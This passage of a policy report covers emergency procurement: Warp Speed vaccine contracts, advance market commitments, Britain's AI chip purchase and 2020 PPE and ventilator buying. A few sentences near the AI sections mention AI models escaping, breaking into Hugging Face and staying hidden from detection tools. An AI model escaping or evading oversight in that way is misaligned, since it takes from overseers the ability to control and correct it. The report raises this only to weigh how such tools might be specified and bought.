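| Pfizer/BioNTech | $1.95 billion, July 2020 | On delivery, after authorisation | December 2020 |
| Moderna | $1.2 billion, August 2020 | At milestones | December 2020 |
| Janssen | $1.0 billion, August 2020 | At milestones | February 2021 |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion, July 2020 | At milestones | July 2022 |
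| Sanofi/GSK | $1.8 billion, July 2020 | At milestones | Never |
| AstraZeneca | $1.2 billion, October 2020 | At milestones | Never |

The government placed $3 billion of first orders for two vaccines that the FDA never authorised. It could cancel both orders and pay only for work done, so $3 billion is the most it could have lost on those orders. The orders were a form of insurance, since nobody could have known in July 2020 which two vaccines would go unauthorised.

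### Other transaction agreements

Most of these orders used other transaction agreements, a US contract type exempt from most ordinary federal purchasing rules. Agencies need specific permission from Congress to use them. The two sides negotiate terms from scratch, which helps attract companies that avoid government work because they fear losing intellectual property or having to install a special accounting system. Seven of these agreements provided $8.9 billion for Covid vaccines.

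GAO found that six Warp Speed agreements took a median of 54 days from the request for proposals to the award, with a range from 27 days to about eight months. In an earlier study, the median for 129 weapons-related contracts was about nine months. The use of other transaction agreements does not seem to explain the difference, because GAO also timed 11 that the Pentagon signed before the pandemic, and their median was nearly ten months. Moderna's August order was an ordinary procurement contract, and it came within weeks of most of the other Warp Speed awards.

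Much of the speed therefore came from shortcuts that officials took alongside the agreements. They reused terms from 2016 and 2017. They let Sanofi, Novavax and AstraZeneca start work before the total cost or full scope was settled, and finished negotiating two to five months later. The CARES Act, an emergency law of March 2020, let the Army's procurement chief approve orders above $500 million, which would normally have gone to an under secretary of defence. It also let the Pentagon notify Congress after signing such an agreement instead of 30 days before, and the Pentagon did so within a week each time.

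### The Pfizer order

A redacted copy of the Pfizer order is public as U.S. Army Contracting Command's *Technical Direction Letter for Medical CRBN Defense Consortium* (2020). The Army asked members of the consortium for proposals on 9 June and ordered the award to Pfizer on 21 July, 42 days later. It instructed Advanced Technology International, the firm that manages the consortium, to issue the agreement to Pfizer, and allowed $97,500 for the firm's costs on the $1.95 billion order.

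The Army's authority covered prototypes, so officials called the 100 million doses a prototype. Formally, Pfizer was demonstrating that it could manufacture and deliver that many doses during a pandemic. The label was partly a workaround, but nobody had ever made an mRNA vaccine on that scale or shipped one across a country at -80°C.

The Army also had less to negotiate because it paid a fixed price per delivered dose. Pfizer funded its own trials, so the Army did not need to agree on how to run them or audit their costs.

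The government gave up a good deal of control in return. Pfizer had to supply 20 items, including the doses, and federal officials had the right to approve only one, an authorisation letter. They could review the others and in some cases comment on them, but they had no right to watch the production line. Pfizer reported in its own formats and did not have to write custom reports beyond those on the list, though it had to send weekly production figures and try to warn the government of anything likely to shift the schedule by a week or more.

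The Pfizer order included an option on up to 500 million more doses, but Pfizer had to accept each request. When the government wanted more in December 2020, it could not use the quick route to a follow-on order, because that required a finished prototype and Pfizer had not yet delivered the first 100 million doses. The Army bought another 200 million through ordinary contracts for $4 billion, or $20 a dose. Its Moderna options, fixed in August, cost $3.50 less a dose.

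Outsiders could see even less. The public copy has the delivery schedule and completion date blacked out. KEI, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, obtained most of the Covid contracts in its collection through information requests and lawsuits. The federal spending database showed $7.2 billion going to Advanced Technology International, which kept about 0.12% and passed nearly all the rest to five drug companies. GAO also criticised the Pentagon for keeping no record of how it managed the risk that such a firm might influence its decisions. The agencies agreed with 11 of GAO's 14 recommendations.

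Losing this oversight of Pfizer's order probably cost taxpayers little, because the FDA checked the vaccine and the government paid only for delivered doses. The milestone contracts were riskier because the government paid companies before their vaccines were proven to work, but it had its own staff in those companies' factories.

### Doses by the target date

The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later. Both were about 95% effective in trials. The programme met its target of delivering first doses by January 2021, but it was still far from its goal of 300 million doses. Companies had released 63.7 million doses by 31 January, about a fifth of the goal, and 226 million by 29 March. The government had contracts for more than enough doses, with 600 million under contract by November and 1.2 billion by April.

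Manufacturing problems caused much of the gap. Staff at one plant told GAO that they waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that used to arrive within a week. Few sites had spare capacity to fill vials, the same shortage that led the British to book a plant in Wales. Experienced production managers were hard to find. The six vaccines also shared suppliers. Emergent BioSolutions, for example, made the active ingredient for both Janssen and AstraZeneca. Only Pfizer did all its own manufacturing.

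The Defense Department could help with such problems. The Army Corps of Engineers supervised construction at vaccine plants, and Warp Speed asked for 16 of the department's staff to do quality control at two sites until the operators could hire their own. Officials also used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to give 18 supply contracts priority over other orders. The State Department sped up visas for foreign engineers who had to install equipment. This work required people with authority, a list of what was missing and experience in logistics, but not an understanding of mRNA.

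They were less successful at the last stage, getting people vaccinated. By 30 December the programme had shipped about 12.4 million doses, but providers had reported giving only 2.8 million first injections, according to GAO figures in HSToday. Slow reporting may account for some of the difference. But GAO also heard that states, which ran the vaccinations with local health departments, often could not tell local organisers how many doses would come or when. In September GAO had recommended that HHS set a timetable for a national distribution plan. As with British testing, the government had put more effort into the part that looked most difficult than into reaching people.

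The Biden administration dropped the Warp Speed name in January 2021. HHS and DOD later dissolved their partnership, and HHS took over its work, according to GAO's *HHS and DOD Transitioned Vaccine Responsibilities to HHS* (2022). This was easier than closing the Vaccine Taskforce, because BARDA still existed and could take the work back.

### The chief scientist's shares

Federal employees must disclose their finances and either sell holdings that conflict with their work or stay out of the related decisions. Slaoui refused the job on those terms, according to ProPublica's *Trump's Vaccine Czar Refuses to Give Up Stock in Drug Company*. HHS instead hired him as a contractor through a consulting firm, for a nominal fee. He left Moderna's board and agreed to sell stock worth $12 million, but he kept about $10 million in GSK shares, which he called his retirement. In late July the programme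 awarded GSK and Sanofi up to $2.1 billion.

Slaoui promised to give the NIH any gain in his GSK shares beyond the average for a group of drug companies, but his contract allowed him to delay the donation until both he and his wife had died. Records that House Democrats released in September showed that two other advisers held shares in Pfizer, which by then had an order worth nearly $2 billion. HHS had certified that the companies in the advisers' portfolios were not working on Covid products, although newspapers had reported Pfizer's Covid work.

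HHS replied that its ethics officers had cleared Slaoui and that he could not commit public money. A board that included the health and defence secretaries approved the investments each week, according to NPR's *After Months Of Questions, A Key Operation Warp Speed Adviser's Contract Emerges* (2020). A contracts lawyer told NPR that the terms were fairly standard and that hiring Slaoui this way was probably quicker than the normal ethics process. Slaoui told an interviewer, "I'm not a decision-maker. But of course, there is significant influence." But Public Citizen, a consumer group, argued that a co-leader of the programme had too much authority to count as a consultant, according to KFF Health News' *How Pharma Money Colors Operation Warp Speed's Quest to Defeat COVID*. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2020) asked for a review of what she called a clear abuse of contracting to evade ethics rules.

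Bingham gave much the same defence, but her firm had agreed to stay out of Covid vaccine companies, whereas Slaoui kept a stake in GSK, a bidder. No evidence has emerged that he steered money to GSK. Britain bought the same vaccine, but this is weak reassurance because Dix's team had its own GSK connections. GSK's share price had also fallen by September.

The arrangement more clearly harmed disclosure. A federal employee in Slaoui's position would have had to file public financial disclosures, and US law has a category of short-term government employee for outside experts. HHS released his contract only at the end of October, more than five months after he started, and after pressure from Congress and the press. By then the programme had placed its first order with each of the six companies.

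### A measurable product and willing sellers

In November 2022 the Federation of American Scientists and two partner organisations brought together Warp Speed's leaders, officials and vaccine makers to discuss where the model could work again. According to Robertson's (2023) summary, *The COVID Emergency is Almost Over*, a programme on that scale suits only national problems that everyone can see are important and urgent, and only when the basic science already exists. Designers of other programmes can still borrow individual parts of the model, such as backing several competing technologies at once.

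Two other conditions mattered at least as much. As in Britain, the government could measure whether what it was buying worked, so even a contract as thin as Pfizer's could be safe. The companies also wanted the money, priority on scarce materials and a huge guaranteed customer, so officials could bargain for access to factories and data, and could turn to another supplier when one refused. If a government needed an AI company's records of its model's escape, the company would not want to sell them, and no other supplier would have them.

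## Advance market commitments: paying for a product that does not exist yet

The vaccine orders of 2020 went to companies that had already started work. Sometimes a government needs a product that nobody is developing, perhaps because the people who would use it are too poor to pay, or because the government is the only likely customer. It can pay researchers to try, or it can promise money to whoever succeeds. Economists call the first push funding and the second pull funding.

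Research grants are push funding, and so was the money that HHS gave Moderna for trials and factories. Pfizer's American order was pull funding because it was payable only on delivery. It was an advance purchase agreement because the contract named Pfizer as the supplier. An advance market commitment, by contrast, is a binding promise to pay a set price for any product that meets a published specification, whoever makes it. A prize is also open to anyone, but the winner is paid once, for the achievement, and has no particular reason to mass-produce the product.

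The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed these commitments in 2004 for vaccines against diseases such as malaria, which mostly affect countries too poor to interest drug companies. Donors would top up the price of a new vaccine until a fixed fund ran out. The country using the vaccine would pay a small share, and in return for the subsidy the company would keep selling at a low price afterwards. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) gave the idea its first formal model.

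### How large the promise has to be

A firm has reason to invest when

p × R > C

where p is the probability that the product works, R is the promised revenue after the cost of making the units, and C is the cost of development. Suppose development costs £40 million and the chance of success is 30%. The promise must then exceed 40 ÷ 0.3, or about £133 million. At exactly that figure the firm breaks even on average, because it loses £40 million seven times out of ten and gains £93 million the other three. Delay raises the price. If the money would arrive only after five years and the firm's investors want 10% a year, the promise has to be about £215 million.

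Ignoring delay, the buyer pays the same on average as for a grant, since a 30% chance of paying £133 million costs £40 million in expectation. But a grant office has to judge each applicant's chances itself, while a promise of £133 million attracts only firms that put their own chances at 30% or better and will stake their own money on it. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020), a review of how the idea has worked in practice, therefore presents pull funding as an addition to grants, not a replacement. A firm without cash may be unable to act on a promise, however generous.

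Firms also have to believe that the buyer will pay the promised price. Once a company has spent its £40 million on development, the buyer can offer barely more than the cost of manufacture, and the company will probably accept because refusing would not recover the money. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A company that foresees it will not start, or will build too small a factory. The usual remedy is to put the fund in escrow, an account that the buyer cannot withdraw from. Kremer and colleagues show that if donors remain free to spend the fund on something else, the basic form of commitment gives firms no incentive to invest.

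### Several firms, and enough factories

The fund must be larger to attract more than one firm. Suppose each firm must spend £40 million for an independent 30% chance of success, and firms that succeed split the fund equally. With a £133 million fund, a second firm could expect to receive only £34 million, so it would stay out.

| Firms competing | Chance that at least one succeeds | Smallest fund that covers their risk |
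|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | £133 million |
| 2 | 51% | £157 million |
| 3 | 66% | £183 million |

With three firms, the buyer pays £120 million on average, which equals their combined development costs. That may be good value in an emergency, when failure would do serious damage. But reserving money for latecomers weakens the reward for being first, and Kremer and colleagues warn that this can substantially raise the total cost when the product is still far from ready.

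In a pandemic it also matters how many doses a company can make, and a simple subsidy per dose does little to increase that. If the £133 million paid an extra £10 on each of the first 13.3 million doses and only one company had a vaccine, that company could collect the whole fund in a year with a large factory, or in ten years with a factory a tenth of the size. The larger factory only brings the money sooner. If the fund earns interest in the meantime, Kremer and colleagues find that the subsidy gives a sole supplier no reason to build more capacity. They propose tying each company's share of the fund to the quantity it commits to supply each year.

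The right design for an advance market commitment depends on how close the product is to ready. If research has barely begun, the fund has to be large enough to pay for invention, and nobody can yet describe the product precisely. If the product is in late trials, most of the research money has already been spent, and the buyer is in effect paying for factories.

### The pneumococcal vaccine

The first real commitment was of this later kind. Pneumococcus, a bacterium, is the leading cause of severe pneumonia, and in the mid-2000s it killed more than 700,000 children under five a year in developing countries. A vaccine against the strains common in rich countries already existed, and vaccines for the strains in poorer countries were in late-stage trials. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to get the newer vaccines made in large quantities and sold cheaply.

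Gavi, an organisation that buys vaccines for low-income countries, launched the scheme in 2009. Manufacturers competed for ten-year supply contracts that capped the price at $3.50 a dose. Gavi expected to need 200 million doses a year, and a company that promised to supply a given share of them received the same share of the fund, as an extra payment on its early doses. In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, which entitled each to 15% of the fund, or $225 million. The donors had made their pledge three years earlier, when the vaccines were already nearly finished.

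By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were distributing the vaccine, and Gavi's annual supply had passed 160 million doses, enough for more than 50 million children. The vaccine still reached just under half of the target children in 2018, partly because India, by far the largest of the 73 countries, began only in 2017 and in a few states. Kremer and colleagues report that more than 150 million children have been immunised and an estimated 700,000 lives saved.

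They do not credit all of that to the commitment, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. Their best evidence is a comparison with rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without such a commitment. Pneumococcal coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster, and shortages were less severe. At the rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have had the vaccine. But this is a single comparison between vaccines that differ in other respects, and all three economists sat on the expert group that helped design the scheme. *Unjournal evals advance market commitments*, a post introducing outside evaluations of the work, describes such figures as "spreadsheet empirics". The commitment probably sped up supply, but it is uncertain by how much. The first two vaccines were already in trials before the commitment. A third,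 from the Serum Institute of India, qualified in 2019 after receiving grants as well.

Activists complained that $3.50 was more than a dose cost to make. Kremer and colleagues answer that the price has to match the lowest offer a company will accept, which can be well above the manufacturing cost because the company has a factory to pay for and may fear that richer customers will demand the same discount. Donors don't know that figure, and guessing too low is the worse mistake because children then go without a vaccine. Kremer and colleagues calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if the lower price carried at least a 4% risk of the companies refusing, although that threshold depends on what else the donors could have done with the savings.

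They also concede that the activists were partly right. The price later fell to $2.90 and both companies stayed, so at least one of them would probably have signed for less in 2010. Lower-income countries in the Americas were paying $12 or more a dose at the time of the review, so even a price higher than necessary was a large discount. The argument from asymmetric risk is a good one, but it would also justify $5 or $10 unless the buyer had some independent idea of what the companies needed.

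### COVAX

In 2020 Gavi used the same label for Covid vaccines. COVAX, the international scheme to supply vaccines to countries that could not compete for their own, included a $2 billion advance market commitment that offered manufacturers guaranteed volumes before any vaccine was licensed. In practice Gavi made deals with individual companies, so the result looked much more like a set of advance purchase agreements.

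COVAX aimed to ship two billion vaccine doses by the end of 2021 but shipped fewer than half. Richer governments, including Britain and the United States, had ordered first, while COVAX was still raising money. Then India, home to COVAX's main early supplier, the Serum Institute, restricted vaccine exports in the spring of 2021 as infections there surged.

As the theory had suggested, a guarantee to buy vaccine doses does not quickly increase supply when factories are full. The available doses go to the buyers who reserved them first or to governments that block exports. A buyer that wanted doses in 2021 had to pay for factories in 2020, preferably in more than one country.

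### What the buyer already has to know

The pneumococcal donors had a lot of help in writing their promise. Doctors knew which strains were killing children, and trials could show whether a vaccine protected against them. The World Health Organization and national regulators already had methods for judging vaccines. The donors also commissioned economists to set the subsidy, the price cap and the adjustment for inflation, and the economists changed the original design.

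A government that lacks such help may write requirements so tight that they shut out ideas it had not thought of, and companies have every reason to lobby for wording that fits their own product and excludes a rival's. If the requirements are too loose, the government may have to pay for a product that passes the test but is useless. Kremer and colleagues regard this as a serious problem for products that are years away, because no contract can list everything that could make them unsatisfactory. Their safeguard, which they call a "kill switch", is the small payment by the user country. If a health ministry won't spend even a few cents of its own on a vaccine, the subsidy stops.

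A government that buys for its own use loses most of that safeguard, because the official who approves the product and the customer both work for the government. Its own experts have to judge the product as sceptically as an outside customer would. A market commitment can therefore get a government a vaccine or a machine, but the government has to have the competence to judge the product before it starts, or borrow that competence from elsewhere.

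### Britain's promise to buy AI chips

Britain has since tried the method on AI hardware. In a letter to a House of Lords committee on 21 November 2025, *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would act as a "first customer" for promising British companies. It would commit up to £100 million to buy chips for public supercomputers once the chips met a performance benchmark, subject to due diligence. *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*, a news report that week, traces the idea to the Covid vaccine purchases. It quotes Liz Kendall, then the science secretary, admitting that the sum "sounds small compared to the billions being spent" in the United States and China.

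The commitment grew to £150 million in June 2026. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) made it part of a £750 million supercomputer for researchers and limited it to inference chips, which run AI models after training. A further £250 million for specialised chips is to follow. The plan promised an award "this summer", but it came in December, after the government had abolished the department. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026) announced contracts worth £146.8 million with three British companies: Fractile, OLIX, and Lumai, which uses light instead of electrons to calculate. Raconteur's *UK AI growth funding* pointed out that the plan did not require the chips to come from firms based in Britain, so foreign companies could have won.

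That is just over a year from promise to contracts, and no researcher has yet used the chips. According to DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), the first phase of the supercomputer should go live in early 2028, but in July the department was still looking for a site. EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026) reports that the December announcement gave no delivery timetable or split between the companies. If all goes to plan, the lead time will be a little over two years.

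Ministers call this an advance market commitment. *A decisive shift to power British AI*, the UK government's press release for the June plan, defines the term much as the economists do, as a binding promise tied to technical specifications agreed beforehand. But contracts with three chosen companies are closer to advance purchase agreements that follow a competition. The name matters less to taxpayers than whether the government pays only when a chip meets the benchmark, as Narayan's letter implied. If it pays earlier, the state takes back some of the risk of failure.

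The money is also small for its purpose, averaging £49 million a company before any manufacturing costs. By the formula above, a £49 million promise with a 30% chance of success justifies spending less than £15 million on development. Fractile alone raised £165 million from investors in May 2026, so it was not waiting for a government order before designing its chips. It and the other companies more plausibly gain a working installation that they can show to larger customers. This is a respectable aim for industrial policy, but it is different from getting a missing product developed.

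The government's Sovereign AI fund has also invested in both OLIX and Fractile, so the government will have a financial interest in the results when its officials test those companies' chips. Researchers use the supercomputer for free, so their use doesn't test whether customers would pay for the chips. Publishing how much researchers choose to use each type of chip would partly replace that test.

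Benchmarks go out of date even for chips, which are among the easiest AI products to measure. The June press release requires hardware that outperforms the "current state-of-the-art", and it matters a lot whether "current" means the day of the contract or the day of delivery. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, had already run into this problem. ARIA's *Scaling Compute* (2025) offered up to £2 million for a team to keep adjusting its targets, because the cost of running MLPerf, a standard set of speed tests for AI hardware, keeps changing as chips and techniques improve. ARIA is also spending £50 million, and the business department another £20 million, on a testbed where companies can try new hardware in complete working systems, according to ARIA's programme page, also called *Scaling Compute*. The combined £70 million is almost half the value of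 the chip contracts. The testbed serves other purposes as well, but the comparison gives some idea of what it costs a buyer to be able to check hardware performance.

### Verification devices and defensive software

If the United States and China agreed to slow AI development during a crisis, each might need hardware to tell whether the other was secretly training new models. In *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, Coleman and Lawrence propose that Britain's 2026 AI Taskforce commission scenario planning to identify the exact technology such an agreement would need. The government would then buy the most valuable devices, which would encourage companies such as Amodo, in Sheffield, to develop them. They propose ordinary purchasing, with no set price or open specification. A market commitment would be a natural next step, since few private customers want a device that exists to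 reassure a foreign government.

They are right to put the scenario planning first, because nobody can specify a device that detects a forbidden training run until negotiators have settled what is forbidden, such as a number of chips, an amount of computing or a type of training. Testing would be harder than for a vaccine. People in a vaccine trial catch the virus much as everyone else does, but a government hiding a training run would take the device apart to look for ways round it. The test would therefore need a skilled team trying to cheat, and a device that survived might still fail against a better-funded team. Both countries would also have to trust the result. Britain's chip purchase will take more than two years with established companies and a familiar kind of product, so three years or more from the date of the specification seems a fair guess for a verification device. Some parts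 could come sooner, such as a seal that shows whether anyone has opened a server, because officials can describe and test it without waiting for a treaty.

Software for defence against AI systems could arrive much faster. Britain already pays for some of it, but with push funding. The £100 million research scheme in the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* covers the security of AI agents and involves the National Cyber Security Centre. The first contracts, reported in EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards First Sovereign AI Contracts Worth £5.1 Million* (2026), went to other problems. They provide £3.1 million for AI that can adapt to front-line military conditions and £2 million for an 18-month project to make models cheaper to run.

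Some defensive tools would suit a commitment. If a government wanted a program that finds security flaws in hospital software, its experts could collect several hundred flaws they had found but not yet made public, and the government could pay for any tool that detected enough of them with few false alarms. Companies with a nearly finished product might respond within months. The experts would have to keep the collection secret, replace it after each round, and know how many false alarms a hospital can handle. If a tool checks ten million events a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, staff have 10,000 false alarms to investigate every day. A government that required only a high detection rate could end up paying for a tool that hospitals can't use.

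The standard design also needs altering for software. Copies cost almost nothing to make, so there is little point in a per-unit subsidy to encourage factory building. A prize would be simpler, but it would reward a tool that passed the test even if nobody then used it. The government could instead add to the fee each time a hospital bought or renewed the tool, so that payment would again depend on the judgement of a customer spending its own money.

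Officials in July 2026 would have wanted something harder to buy, a tool that could establish whether the models that broke into Hugging Face were still running somewhere. They could test such a tool by planting harmless programs across a network and counting how many it found, but that would only show that it finds programs like the planted ones. Whether it would also find a capable model trying to stay hidden depends on how such a model would behave, and only people who already understood that could write the specification.

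## British emergency purchasing in 2020: what happens when buyers lack expertise

In the spring of 2020 Britain's hospitals and care homes needed masks, gowns, aprons and gloves, which factories already made in huge quantities. The UK government and the devolved administrations in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland still wasted almost £10 billion of the roughly £14.9 billion they spent on personal protective equipment (PPE), according to *Module 5 Report* (Hallett, 2026), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's study of pandemic purchasing. They also spent more than £25 billion on the NHS Test and Trace testing programme and about £700 million on ventilators.

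The health department classed 3.86 billion items of PPE as unfit to send to hospitals and care homes. Officials also ordered far more than the country needed. Fraud seems to explain little of the waste, since the department puts its losses to fraud at £256 million. Most of the problems arose because buyers did not know how much they needed and could not judge what sellers were offering.

### Twenty-five thousand offers

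Officials had expected existing suppliers to cope. Supply Chain Coordination Ltd, the government-owned company that bought for English hospitals, activated its emergency contracts on 31 January 2020. The suppliers could not deliver, because the rest of the world was buying too. In March the health department set up a new buying unit, the PPE Cell, and staffed it largely with officials from elsewhere in government. Andy Wood, who led the buying, said the unit had little or no experience of purchasing PPE. His instructions on the first day were to "buy as much PPE as we possibly could because people were dying".

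On 23 March Cabinet Office officials warned the department not to appeal to the public for supplies until it had a system for sorting the replies. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, made the appeal anyway on 10 April. About 15,000 suppliers sent 25,000 offers in roughly 15 weeks. Hancock argued that any increase in offers was worth having, but Gareth Rhys Williams, the government's chief commercial officer, suspected that the appeal had yielded very little extra equipment.

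The unit put each offer through eight steps, each handled by a different team. This let a large new workforce start quickly, because each person had to learn only one task. But no team could begin work on an offer until the previous team had finished with it, and even good offers took weeks. Chris Hall, a manager in the unit, wrote in April that officials had "designed the least efficient process possible". On one day in May, officials were assessing 6,063 offers, 2,400 more were ready for examination, and three were about to become contracts.

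Very few people could tell a good supplier from a bad one. At first, one or two officials checked the finances and credibility of about 20 British companies a day. The unit's online portal received about 3,000 offers in its first week, which would have taken those officials five months to check. By late June the unit had 611 officials, 34 consultants and 148 other external advisers, so it was no longer short of staff, but most of these people had learned about PPE on the job.

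### Aprons, forged certificates and missing data

The new buyers had no simple guide to what they were buying. British law treats a mask as PPE if it protects the wearer and as a medical device if it protects the patient, with a different regulator for each. In May a committee of regulators and health bodies classed aprons as medical devices, but in August two regulators agreed that they were PPE. The Health and Safety Executive wrote an eight-page paper on the question, and meanwhile manufacturers did not know which specification to follow.

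Sellers also forged safety certificates, some from nonexistent testing laboratories, and untrained buyers could not spot the fakes. In June 2020 the Welsh Government and a trade association published an illustrated guide to counterfeit certificates. The department had brought in quality specialists in April, but that month senior officials also asked buyers to "take slightly more risk on due diligence" to avoid losing offers. Much of the checking therefore happened after delivery. By 9 April, 4.5 million items were waiting for inspection at the main warehouse.

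Nobody knew how much equipment hospitals were using, because most kept no electronic record of their stock. Consultants from McKinsey and Efficio helped the department to model demand, but they had to use estimates and erred on the high side. Until May the buyers could not track when their orders would arrive. Three teams inside the unit bought from China, from British manufacturers and from new suppliers, while Supply Chain Coordination Ltd kept buying separately. The teams sometimes bid against each other. Officials who hear of shortages and cannot see what is already on its way tend to order more. By June the models showed that the unit would have far more than the country needed.

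### The High Priority Lane

Companies and individuals with PPE to sell also wrote to ministers, MPs and senior officials, who passed the offers on and often chased the buyers for updates. In March Emily Lawson, a senior NHS England official, decided to send the most promising of these offers to a separate mailbox. The team that handled them became known as the VIP Lane and later as the High Priority Lane. It ran until May and was meant partly to stop the chasing from disrupting everyone else.

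The lane was based on the assumption that a credible person would recommend a credible supplier. Hallett found that nearly two-thirds of the referrers had not checked the suppliers they recommended. The buyers lacked the expertise to judge PPE, so they relied on the referrer's status instead. The Vaccine Taskforce had also relied on personal connections, but the people who vouched for its experts knew the drug industry.

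Suppliers in the lane had an advantage because officials aimed to contact them within 24 hours, gave each of them a caseworker and told them how to improve their offers. Speed mattered because the unit generally stopped treating an offer as credible after two weeks. Of about 508 officials, 38 worked on the lane, including some of the most experienced, although it handled fewer than 3% of the suppliers.

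Hallett compared the lane's contracts with the department's other PPE contracts. In the table, the number and value of the other contracts, and the percentages in the last row, are calculated from her totals.

| | High Priority Lane | Other suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers making offers | 430 | 15,194 |
| Suppliers winning contracts | 54 (13%) | 160 (1%) |
| Number of contracts | 117 | 257 |
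| Value of contracts | £4.2 billion | About £4.4 billion |
| Contracts made directly with manufacturers | 11% | 28% |
| Average unit price for each type of PPE | Higher | Lower |
| Share of contracts with performance problems | Higher | Lower |
| Contracts with a confirmed quality problem | 21 (18%) | 19 (7%) |

Hallett puts a lane supplier's chance of winning a contract at about 13 times that of other suppliers, although the unrounded figures give 12. This alone does not prove favouritism. Hall and Max Cairnduff, who ran the lane from April, both said that its offers were larger and better, and its average contract was about twice the size of other suppliers'. But the lane's contracts turned out worse, which suggests that officials had not picked out the better offers.

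Timing may explain part of this, because the lane closed in May and its contracts date from the months when prices were highest and checks were loosest. The price comparison is also weak evidence, since it leaves out contracts for several types of PPE and ignores differences in specification. The gap in quality is harder to dismiss. At the least, a recommendation from somebody important was a poor guide to which suppliers would deliver.

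Hallett found no evidence of cronyism or corruption by ministers or officials in the final decisions to award or reject contracts. She did find that offers in the lane were favoured earlier in the process, when they faced easier sorting criteria, moved faster and received more help. She concluded that the system was unintentionally biased towards people with connections to the government. Of the 36 people who referred successful offers, 15 had links to the governing Conservative Party and none had links to any other party. Opposition MPs also referred suppliers. Rachel Reeves, then a Labour shadow minister, referred about 20, and officials rejected them all as unsuitable.

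The case of David Meller illustrates the difference between favourable treatment and corruption. Meller, whose company worked in fashion, was a friend of the Cabinet Office minister Michael Gove and had donated to his 2016 leadership campaign. Gove asked his staff to make sure officials followed up Meller's offer. He told the inquiry that he had no influence on the outcome and that no minister awarded contracts. But purchasing officials recorded that Meller had "Michael Gove's ear", and his company won seven contracts worth about £164 million. Hallett argues that officials had no reason to record who had referred an offer unless the referral affected how they treated it.

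In 2022 the High Court ruled that the high-priority lane for PPE offers was unlawful because it breached the duty to treat offers equally. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 'In Brief' summary* (2026), its chair, Baroness Hallett, blames "a fundamental lack of readiness rather than ill-intention". She is withholding a chapter on one supplier, PPE Medpro, until any criminal proceedings end.

### What the emergency rules allowed

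British purchasing law lets public bodies award a contract without competition in an extreme emergency. A normal competition takes at least 40 to 65 days. The health department awarded all of its roughly 400 PPE contracts without competition, compared with about 7% of British public contracts in 2019.

Direct awards let the department skip competition, but it still had to manage conflicts of interest and publish basic details of each contract within 30 days. It missed that deadline for 504 of 535 contracts, partly because staff had to gather the information by hand.

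The conflict of interest form covered only new suppliers' links to the health department and its agencies. Ayanda Capital, which won a £252.5 million contract for masks, had an adviser who had sat on the Board of Trade, another government body. An official in the trade department vouched for him. The company truthfully declared no conflict because the form did not cover other departments. Hallett thinks officials should have spotted at least the appearance of a conflict and dealt with it.

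The Treasury tried to control prices by telling the department to make reasonable efforts to pay no more than 25% above the recent average price. But this limit rose with the market, so it could catch a seller charging far more than others but not hold down the total cost. Only three finance officials were assigned to approve purchases. They handled an average of about four offers a day, and sometimes 11, each with up to a dozen documents.

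Since February 2025, a new law has required public bodies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to assess conflicts of interest, use a central website, and publish notices both before and after a direct award. Hallett doubts that the website will achieve much unless it collects the information automatically. Scotland already had a central website in 2020, but its health service still published 59 of 74 notices late.

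### The Ventilator Challenge

The government also feared a shortage of ventilators and set out to have more made in Britain. The health service had 6,000 to 8,000, and according to forecasts in February and March 2020 it might need between 59,000 and 138,000 ventilator beds. A public appeal on 16 March drew 5,300 offers by early May, and Rhys Williams said that sorting them "nearly broke the back of the team". The programme did not depend on these offers, because Boris Johnson, the Prime Minister, had also called a meeting of about 60 companies that officials thought could probably help.

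The programme began with a specification that Ramani Moonesinghe, NHS England's clinical director for critical care, wrote with her husband, an engineer, in one working day on 13 March. A committee then brought together Cabinet Office staff, intensive care doctors, the medicines and devices regulator, and a professor who reported on tests of each design. The regulator commented while engineers were still designing, so they could fix problems as they arose.

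Officials teamed small ventilator companies, which had designs but could not make them in large numbers, with car and aircraft manufacturers, which had factories and quality controls but had never made a ventilator. Penlon, one of the small companies, joined Ford, McLaren, Siemens, Airbus and others, and the group had a production contract on 26 March, 13 days after the programme began. Another group, led by Smiths Medical, took longer because its members argued with the Cabinet Office over who would be liable if something went wrong.

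By July the programme had supplied more than 15,000 ventilators, which would normally have taken about four and a half years. The target had been 30,000 by the end of April. The health service needed far fewer than forecast, so there was no shortage and the programme never had to meet the demand it was created for.

Officials awarded five ventilator contracts to three companies. Four other companies had workable prototypes but received no order because demand had fallen by June. Ministers had encouraged officials to buy from the vacuum cleaner maker Dyson. Officials made its order conditional on the regulator's approval, then gave it no contract because they judged its ventilator less suitable for patients than others. The government wrote off £143.1 million spent on designs and parts it did not use. Like the vaccines that arrived late, these were partly insurance in case the other options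 failed.

The same clinicians had less success with ventilators from abroad. There was no time to test the models, so they had to base their recommendations on little more than manufacturers' marketing material. They had set the requirements for the British designs and seen independent test results. The first foreign model was meant for moving patients, and a doctor at a Birmingham hospital trust warned that it could cause "significant patient harm, including death". The department withdrew it in April and got back 70% of the price.

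Ventilators were easier to buy well than PPE, because officials could test a handful of designs one by one. John Manners-Bell, a supply chain expert who advised the inquiry, thought the big manufacturers might have helped more by finding scarce parts for existing ventilator makers. Even so, a similar method worked for PPE. Paul Deighton, who took charge of British PPE production in April 2020, chose manufacturers that could adapt, such as plastic bag makers that switched to aprons. His team received its first aprons within 25 days. About 29% of its contracts had performance problems, compared with 56% of the contracts for PPE from China. However, Britain could not make gloves, because it lacked the raw materials and factories.

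### Consultants in Test and Trace

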